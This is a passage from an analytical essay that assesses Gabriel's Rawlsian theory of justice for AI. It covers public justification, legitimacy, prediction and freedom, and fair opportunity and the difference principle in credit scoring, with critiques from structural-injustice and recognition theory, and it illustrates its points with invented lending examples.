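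The researchers found that participants behind the veil gave more thought to fairness, and that neither politics nor attitudes to risk explained the difference. This makes the veil seem useful in practice, but it also means the experiment did not reproduce Rawls's original position. Rawls's parties choose out of caution, whereas the participants seem to have been thinking directly about what was fair, so their choices are little help in settling Rawls's dispute with Harsanyi. The researchers told PsyPost that they had studied only this harvesting scenario, and that it would be good to see whether the results hold for other uses of AI and in other cultures.

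Weidinger and colleagues treat the veil of ignorance as a way to choose principles for AI in general. Their study does not rely on the basic-structure argument, since an assistant that helps four people gather wood is not a major social institution. Their results still fit Gabriel's earlier conclusion that AI should give particular attention to the worst-off.

In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) move further from the essay. They argue that two common goals for alignment, following human intentions and being "helpful, honest and harmless", give too little guidance when a system affects several parties. Suppose a manager asks an assistant to write a report that hides a colleague's contribution. The manager has some claim to the assistant's help, and the colleague has a claim to fair treatment, but an assistant told to follow the user's intentions would ignore the colleague's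 claim. Gabriel and Keeling also think these goals have the wrong kind of justification, because they neglect the need to justify AI systems' behavior to the people it affects. They propose aligning AI with principles that come out of a fair process.

The newer argument keeps the demand for public justification but supports it differently. The colleague has a claim because the assistant's action affects him, whether or not the assistant belongs to the basic structure. The newer argument therefore applies more easily to general assistants, which were hard to fit into the older one. It is also less definite about which principles AI should follow. In the 2022 essay, Gabriel told developers to follow Rawls's principles, whereas a fair process might produce principles that Rawls would reject. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) combines the two approaches, citing the 2022 essay for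 the idea that AI should respect a society's guiding principles and the 2020 paper for the idea that those principles should come from fair deliberation.

Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, object that collective procedures only move the moral questions into the design of the procedure, where someone still has to decide who takes part, how to measure their judgements and how to combine them. In the harvesting study, for example, the researchers decided which principles the participants could choose from. Gabriel and Keeling can accept this, because they need a fair procedure rather than a morally neutral one. But they then have to explain what makes a procedure fair, and people may disagree about that as much as they do about justice.

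### Legitimate procedure and authority

In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, Lazar (2024) argues that whether power is justified depends not only on the values it serves but also on how its holders use it and whether they have a right to it. His example is Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what users may post. He thinks that the board's decisions are often reasonable and its procedures impeccable, but that it lacks the authority to govern because Facebook created it unilaterally. In his view, authority has to come from the community subject to the power, through democratic procedures. He therefore criticizes AI companies for treating alignment as a matter of improving what their models do while deciding safety questions on their own and out of public view.

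Lazar's account also strengthens the case for publicity. A law normally has to be public to work, because people can't obey a rule they have never heard of, but software can enforce a rule by removing the option to break it. Meta, for example, stopped users of its virtual world from groping one another's avatars by making it impossible to get close enough. Lazar imagines a city, "Pre-Emptopolis", in which software prevents every forbidden act. Nobody needs to know the rules, and nobody can protest by breaking them. Gabriel's argument for publicity mentions the state's use of coercion, but Pre-Emptopolis would need public justification even though it coerces no one.

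Publishing a system's principles may not show how the system will apply them. Lazar notes that the first "constitution" Anthropic used to train its model Claude combined principles from sources as different as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service without ranking them, which left much of the weighing to the model. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) identifies a similar problem with annotators, the people who judge which of a model's answers is better. When principles conflict, annotators have to decide which matters more, and the results may be arbitrary unless someone examines their choices. A meaningful public account would therefore have to include decisions in hard cases as well as the principles.

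Lazar's challenge seems right, but it adds to Gabriel's argument more than it refutes it. Gabriel's publicity condition partly covers how institutions use power, and his support for consulting citizens touches on who should hold it, but he says little about appeals or about who may authorize a system. A lender could adopt a scoring model that satisfied Rawls's principles and still give rejected applicants no way to contest its decisions. Lazar also differs from Gabriel in his main subject. He explicitly leaves out the models that judges use for bail and focuses mostly on software that connects people, such as social media, search engines and chatbots, so his account is most useful for the systems Gabriel was least sure about.

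Lazar also doubts that such systems can be neutral between different ideas of a good life. A legislature can leave people free to do something by not legislating about it, but a platform's designers have to build each option before anyone can use it, and they decide how prominent it will be. This makes public reason harder to achieve on a platform than in law, although a society could still require designers to explain their choices.

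### Predicting the behaviour of free citizens

One can also combine arguments from Karl Popper and Rawls to challenge any use of large-scale, long-term predictions of human behaviour in decisions about the basic structure. Popper argued that reliable long-range forecasts are possible only for isolated, stable and repetitive systems such as the solar system, and that modern society is not such a system. Rawls denied the parties in the original position any reliable basis for estimating how likely different social conditions are.

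That conclusion is too strong. Rawls limited what the parties know about probabilities when they choose principles, but legislators who later apply those principles may use what economists know. They could hardly follow the difference principle without estimating which policies would most help the poor. Rawls also said that any ethical theory worth attention takes consequences into account. Popper's point is better as a warning about evidence. Credit-scoring models commonly predict default over the next year or two, which is easier to check than a forecast for a full 30-year mortgage. But since a low score can make default more likely, lenders should keep testing even these short-term predictions.

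Schultz (2026) raises a deeper objection in *Can Algorithms Really Treat Us Fairly?*, an article for the Prindle Institute. Rawls regarded citizens as free because they can form, revise and pursue their own idea of a good life and make valid claims on their own behalf. Schultz doubts that an algorithm can treat anyone as free in this sense, since it does not think and works by treating behaviour as predictable. If COMPAS gives a defendant a 75% chance of fleeing and the court refuses bail, he asks in what sense the algorithm has treated the defendant as free. Having a judge make the final decision does not help if the score is the judge's only reason.

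But predicting what people will do doesn't by itself deny their freedom. Judges estimated the risk that defendants would flee long before they had software, and people routinely predict what their friends will do. How the court responds to the person matters more. Suppose a defendant missed an earlier hearing because she had no childcare, and has now arranged some. A judge who listens and may change the decision treats her as someone who can make claims and alter her plans, unlike a judge who only reads out the score. Schultz allows that a decision may be fair if the judge has independent reasons that respect the defendant's freedom. On that reading, he objects to decisions that rest on a score alone, and his argument gives another reason for the explanations and appeals discussed above.

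Schultz assumes that an algorithm could never regard someone as free. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue that AI systems could in principle have the two moral powers that Rawls attributed to citizens, a sense of justice and a conception of the good, even if they could not feel anything. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar do not think current systems have these powers. If future systems did, they could make claims of justice themselves, whereas Gabriel considers AI only as part of the institutions that owe justice to people.

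## Fair opportunity and the position of the worst-off

Even if a lender respects every basic liberty and explains its credit model to the public, the model may leave some people with far worse prospects than others. Rawls's second principle covers such inequalities. Gabriel applies both of its conditions to AI, and both go further than most technical work on fairness.

### More than removing bias

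Formal equality of opportunity means that nobody loses out because of race, sex or another protected characteristic when a decision is made. Fair equality of opportunity also covers what happened earlier in people's lives. On Gabriel's reading, it means that society should try to remove the effects of race, sex, class and other accidents of birth.

Suppose a lender approves everyone who scores at least 650, using a model that contains no information about family background. The lender approves 600 of 1,000 applicants who grew up in rich districts and 300 of 1,000 who grew up in poor ones. (The numbers in this section are invented.) Formally, the lender has treated everyone alike. But people from the poor districts may score lower because they had no parents to help with a missed payment, or because the model counts mortgage payments but not the rent they paid for years. *Fairness as Equality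 of Opportunity* (2021) compares people in this position to Sisyphus. A fair competition does little for groups that, because of severe discrimination, may never get the chance to develop the qualifications it rewards.

Gabriel links fair opportunity to a debate about antidiscrimination law that Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst describe. One view, "anticlassification", is that the law should stop decision-makers from treating members of protected groups unfairly. The other, "antisubordination", is that it should end the inequality of status between groups. Gabriel thinks the second view is closer to Rawls, and concludes that AI in major institutions should help correct society's biases rather than just avoid adding to them.

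The gap between 600 and 300 is a reason to look for causes, but it doesn't prove that the lender has violated fair equality of opportunity. Rawls compared people with the same talent and willingness to use it, and approval rates measure neither. If the lender starts counting rent payments and another 150 applicants from poor districts reach 650, the old model was underrating them. The remaining gap, between 450 and 600, may come from bad schools or low wages, which a lender can't fix. *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* (2023) acknowledges that fair equality of opportunity covers much more than statistical measures can address.

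It is also unclear how well fair equality of opportunity applies to credit. Rawls wrote the principle for access to offices and positions, and a loan is neither, although someone may need one to train for a job or open a shop. The principle applies more naturally to hiring software. An assessment of credit probably has to rely more on the difference principle.

### Consistent treatment and similar outcomes

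To raise approvals in the poor districts from 450 to 600, the lender might have to lower the cutoff for those applicants, say to 610. Someone with a score of 630 would then get a loan if she grew up in a poor district but not if she grew up in a rich one. Gabriel concedes that his account may produce this kind of tension. He derives consistent treatment of individuals from the liberty principle, and similar outcomes for groups from fair equality of opportunity.

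In support he cites a mathematical result by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan. Erman, Furendal and Möller, in *Algorithmic Fairness and Feasibility*, explain that it concerns two criteria, sufficiency and separation. For a lender scoring applicants from two groups, sufficiency means roughly that the same score goes with the same chance of repayment in both groups. Separation means that people who would repay are equally likely to get a loan whichever group they belong to, and the same holds for people who would default. Except in extraordinary circumstances, a model with imperfect predictions cannot fully meet both criteria if the groups repay at different rates.

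The original 600 and 300 approvals illustrate the problem. Suppose that in each group, 90% of approved applicants repay and 40% of rejected applicants would have repaid. The lender's decisions are then equally reliable for both groups.

| | Rich districts | Poor districts |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, and repay | 540 | 270 |
| Rejected, but would have repaid | 160 | 280 |
| All who would repay | 700 | 550 |
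| Share of good borrowers rejected | 23% | 51% |

A good borrower from a poor district is more than twice as likely to be turned away.

Both criteria compare groups, however, so the result doesn't establish the conflict between individuals and groups that Gabriel describes. Binns (2019) argues in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* that this conflict rests on a misconception and that the two kinds of fairness are not fundamentally opposed. One reason to agree is that consistency means treating like cases alike, and people can dispute which cases are alike. Two applicants who score 630 pose the same predicted risk, but they may have faced very different obstacles, and fair equality of opportunity makes those obstacles relevant.

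The liberty principle also seems to require less consistency than Gabriel suggests. The rule of law requires officials to apply rules impartially, and an agency could impartially apply a published rule that contained two cutoffs. The second principle would then determine whether the rule is a good one. Because basic liberties take priority, if identical cutoffs were a basic liberty, any corrective measure that used different ones would be unjust, however much good it did.

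### The difference principle as a test of design

Gabriel derives two standards from the difference principle. At a minimum, a technology must not make the most disadvantaged member of society worse off in absolute terms, however efficient it is. The higher standard is that an AI system should make the worst-off at least as well off as any alternative design would.

Suppose a lender could choose among three models. The first would save the average borrower $300 a year but cost the poorest borrowers $50. The second would save the average borrower $200 and the poorest $40, and the third would save the average borrower $120 and the poorest $90. The minimum requirement rules out the first model, and the higher standard selects the third. Gabriel admits that this standard could be exacting. It is also open-ended, because someone can always think of another design. A workable version would have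 to compare only designs that a lender could afford to run.

The lender would also need to know how each model affects people's lives, and *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* warns that this information is often missing. The difference principle concerns long-term welfare, and no clear measure of welfare works for every use of AI. The paper suggests looking instead at how a system distributes a particular good, such as loans or healthcare. This is sensible for healthcare but riskier for credit, because borrowers who can't repay a loan end up worse off. If every loan to a poor household counted as a benefit, reckless lending could appear just.

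### Who counts as worst-off

Silva (2025), in *Justice and AI Fairness*, points out that Rawls's worst-off are the people with the least income or wealth, not groups defined by race or gender. Some AI researchers have assumed otherwise. The difference principle therefore doesn't directly rule out a hiring tool that ranks well-paid women below well-paid men. Fair equality of opportunity does, so Gabriel can still object to the tool, but he has to appeal to that principle instead.

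Gabriel writes of the least advantaged "member" of society, as if he meant a single person, but Rawls had a group in mind. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) notes that Rawls always illustrated the principle with the average expectations of social classes. According to *Who are the least advantaged?* (2006), he gave priority to the total or average benefits of a group that includes more than the very worst-off individuals. This distinction affects decisions such as whether to adopt a new credit model. The model might offer affordable loans to 10,000 more poor households but reject 200 that the old model approved. If one of those 200 became the poorest household in the country, the new model would fail a test based only on the single worst-off household, but it could easily pass Rawls's.

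Gabriel also shifts between the least advantaged member of society and the least advantaged member of "that system". In mortgage lending these are usually different people, because the poorest rarely apply for mortgages. A model that did the most it could for the poorest applicant might do nothing for people in shelters, and it could hurt renters if it pushed up house prices. Rawls's principle applies to society as a whole, so the effects on people who never apply must count too.

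### Why later redistribution is not enough

Gabriel agrees that redistribution is an important part of justice, but he thinks designers have opportunities to prevent inequality that no one has later. A government that let companies build whatever systems they like and then compensated the losers through taxes and benefits could miss those opportunities. He emphasizes self-esteem, which money paid afterwards may not restore. For instance, if welfare software wrongly marks a family as suspected cheats, repaying their lost benefits can't undo the months they spent being treated as suspects.

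This is a good reason to care about design, but it doesn't show that changing the design is always the best remedy. Suppose a lenient credit model would cost lenders $10 million and leave poor borrowers $4 million better off, while a tax could take the same $10 million from lenders and give those borrowers $8 million. The difference principle itself would then favour the tax, unless access to credit gave people a standing that cash could not.

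### When separately fair systems add up badly

Franke (2024), in *Rawlsian Algorithmic Fairness and a Missing Aggregation Property of the Difference Principle*, argues that satisfying the difference principle in each separate situation doesn't guarantee that society as a whole satisfies it. This is a problem for researchers who try to protect the worst-off by building the principle into individual algorithms.

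The following example is this report's own, not Franke's. Two AI systems each pay the same two people, A and B. The first can pay them (2, 2) or (1, 6), and the second can pay them (2, 2) or (6, 1), with A's payment listed first. The table gives the two systems' combined payments.

| | Second system pays (2, 2) | Second system pays (6, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| **First system pays (2, 2)** | (4, 4) | (8, 3) |
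| **First system pays (1, 6)** | (3, 8) | (7, 7) |

If the designers of each system protect whoever does worst in it, both sets of designers choose (2, 2), and A and B end up with 4 each. The two rejected options together would have given them 7 each.

Telling the designers to consider the total doesn't help. If only one of the systems changes, the worse-off person gets 3 instead of 4, so each team has a reason to leave its system unchanged. Only someone who can consider both systems together will find the better pair. Once that pair is in place, each team would have the same kind of reason to keep it, because changing one system back would reduce somebody's total from 7 to 3. The result therefore depends partly on where a society starts.

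The difficulty predates the debate about algorithms. Paseau and Saunders (2015) observed in *Fairness and Aggregation* that two unfair distributions can cancel out, and that two individually fair distributions can be unfair together.

How much this matters in practice depends on whether the same people do badly in each system. In the example, A does badly in one system and B in the other, so their losses offset each other. If both systems offered (1, 6) as the unequal option, choosing it twice would give (2, 12), and protecting the worst-off in each system would have been right. Credit, insurance and housing may often be like this, since someone with a low income and little financial history is likely to do badly in all three. Franke's logical point still holds, but protecting the worst-off separately in each system is less likely to backfire in such cases.

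A published response, *If the Difference Principle Won't Make a Real Difference in Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), questions how practical Rawlsian principles are and suggests that broader policies, such as taxing billionaires or introducing a universal basic income, may do more to reduce inequality. These policies act on the overall distribution, so they avoid the problem of adding up separate decisions. They are also compatible with Rawls, who counted taxation among the institutions that the difference principle governs. But they are largely the kind of later redistribution that Gabriel considers insufficient, and a basic income would not clear a family wrongly accused of fraud.

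Gabriel's standard can meet Franke's objection only if it applies to combinations of systems and institutions. His wording allows this, since he says a system that falls short risks being part of a *practice* that is not fully legitimate. His minimum requirement needs the same adjustment. If the two systems in the example have to change one at a time, moving from (4, 4) to (7, 7) means passing through (3, 8) or (8, 3), which a strict ban on making the worst-off worse off would block. The requirement could instead apply to the completed reform, perhaps with compensation for anyone who loses temporarily.

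This version gives most of the responsibility to legislatures and regulators, who can compare whole packages of policies. A single lender can't see how its model interacts with every insurer and welfare office, so it would only have to measure how the model affects poor borrowers, report the results and follow rules that take the wider system into account. The drawback is that engineers could no longer work out the just design from the principle alone.

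### Structural injustice

Other critics think a focus on distribution is too narrow. Many of them draw on the political theorist Iris Marion Young, who wrote that structural injustice exists when social processes put large groups under systematic threat of domination or deprivation while giving others more opportunities. It can arise even if everyone follows accepted rules and nobody intends harm.

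*Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice* (Kasirzadeh, 2022) gives the example of Mandy, a low-paid single mother in a city where a technology company's well-paid staff have driven up housing costs. Her landlord evicts her so that he can renovate and charge more. Under public pressure, the company makes its loan algorithm satisfy a measure of equal opportunity, and Mandy gets the largest loan available. The company boasts that it has put social justice into practice. But Mandy still can't afford to live in the city, and she will probably fall into debt.

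The example is very effective against a company that checks only its algorithm's outputs, but less so against Gabriel. If the loan leaves Mandy worse off in the long run, the difference principle counts against it, and Rawls's basic structure includes the property laws that shape her rent. But the example exposes a weakness in using the principle to test designs, because the company could compare every possible loan algorithm and choose the best one for Mandy without ever examining its own part in the housing shortage.

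Kasirzadeh uses Young's account of responsibility to fill this gap. People who take part in processes that produce injustice share responsibility for changing them, even if they are not to blame. How much they should do depends on their power, privilege, interest and ability to organize with others. This gives the company duties that go beyond its algorithm. Kasirzadeh regards structural and distributive justice as complements, a view compatible with Gabriel's essay.

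Silva goes further and advises AI ethicists not to use Rawls at all when dealing with racist or sexist outputs. One reason is that Rawls's theory contains no account of structural power. Another is that it describes a just society and how to move towards one, and was not meant to correct particular injustices. Silva follows the philosopher A. John Simmons's reading of Rawls, on which people may even leave a case of racism alone if removing it would set back progress towards a just society.

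Silva illustrates structural power with a real classroom exercise by Jane Elliott, an Iowa schoolteacher. After Martin Luther King's assassination, Elliott told her pupils that blue-eyed people were better than brown-eyed people, and gave the blue-eyed children privileges. Silva then imagines Suzy, a clever brown-eyed girl, whose teacher stops noticing her raised hand because the teacher is used to looking at the other side of the room. Similarly, Amazon's recruitment software learned from the CVs of past employees, most of them men, and favoured male applicants.

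Silva's claim that Rawls is no use here seems too strong. Both the playground rules and the recruitment tool violate fair equality of opportunity, and the teacher's announcement undermines the children's self-respect. But Rawls's principles don't explain how a teacher comes to overlook a raised hand, or how anyone would find out. Young's approach is better at this. Silva recommends discussion groups in which people compare experiences, as women did before they had the term "sexual harassment". People who had each blamed a parole refusal on bad luck might discover a pattern and report it to the developers. Such groups could find biases that developers miss, especially where privacy law limits the use of data on race or gender. But a lender couldn't learn from them where to set its cutoff, and that decision would still require principles.

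### Recognition and self-respect

Generative AI raises a different problem, because a chatbot or image generator can demean people without being used to decide who gets a loan. In *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI*, Engelmann and Susser (2026) argue that we should judge a system's portrayals of social groups by whether they are just rather than whether they are accurate. If most doctors in a country are men, images that mostly show male doctors may be accurate and still help keep women in a lower position.

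Their standard comes from the philosopher Nancy Fraser, who thought that justice requires arrangements that let all adults interact as peers. For that, people need enough resources, and institutions must not treat some kinds of people as inferior. Fraser's example is a black Wall Street banker who can't get a taxi to stop. He already has plenty of money, so giving him more wouldn't help.

Gabriel can reply that Rawls's list of primary goods includes the social bases of self-respect. Engelmann and Susser report a long dispute about this kind of answer. Some theorists think status and self-respect are goods a society can distribute, while Young and others object that respect is a relationship between people and can't be divided into shares. Rawls's phrase avoids part of the objection, because institutions can control the bases of self-respect, such as equal rights and courteous treatment, without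 distributing self-respect itself.

The difference principle is still a poor fit for respect. Paying surgeons more may benefit the poor by attracting people to medicine, but it is hard to see how treating some citizens as inferior could benefit those citizens. Equality seems a better rule for public standing than the greatest benefit to the worst-off. The principle's scope is also a problem, since Gabriel was unsure whether principles of distributive justice apply to search engines and recommender systems, and image generators raise the same doubt. Engelmann and Susser's standard applies to them more directly.

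Gabriel accepts that concerns about justice in AI can have grounds other than distributive justice. This answers the charge that he ignores other kinds of injustice, but it leaves him without a way to settle conflicts between different kinds. For example, a welfare program might be able to pay the poorest families more only by subjecting them to humiliating checks. Gabriel's version of the difference principle counts both the money and the loss of standing, but he does not say how much of one could make up for the other.
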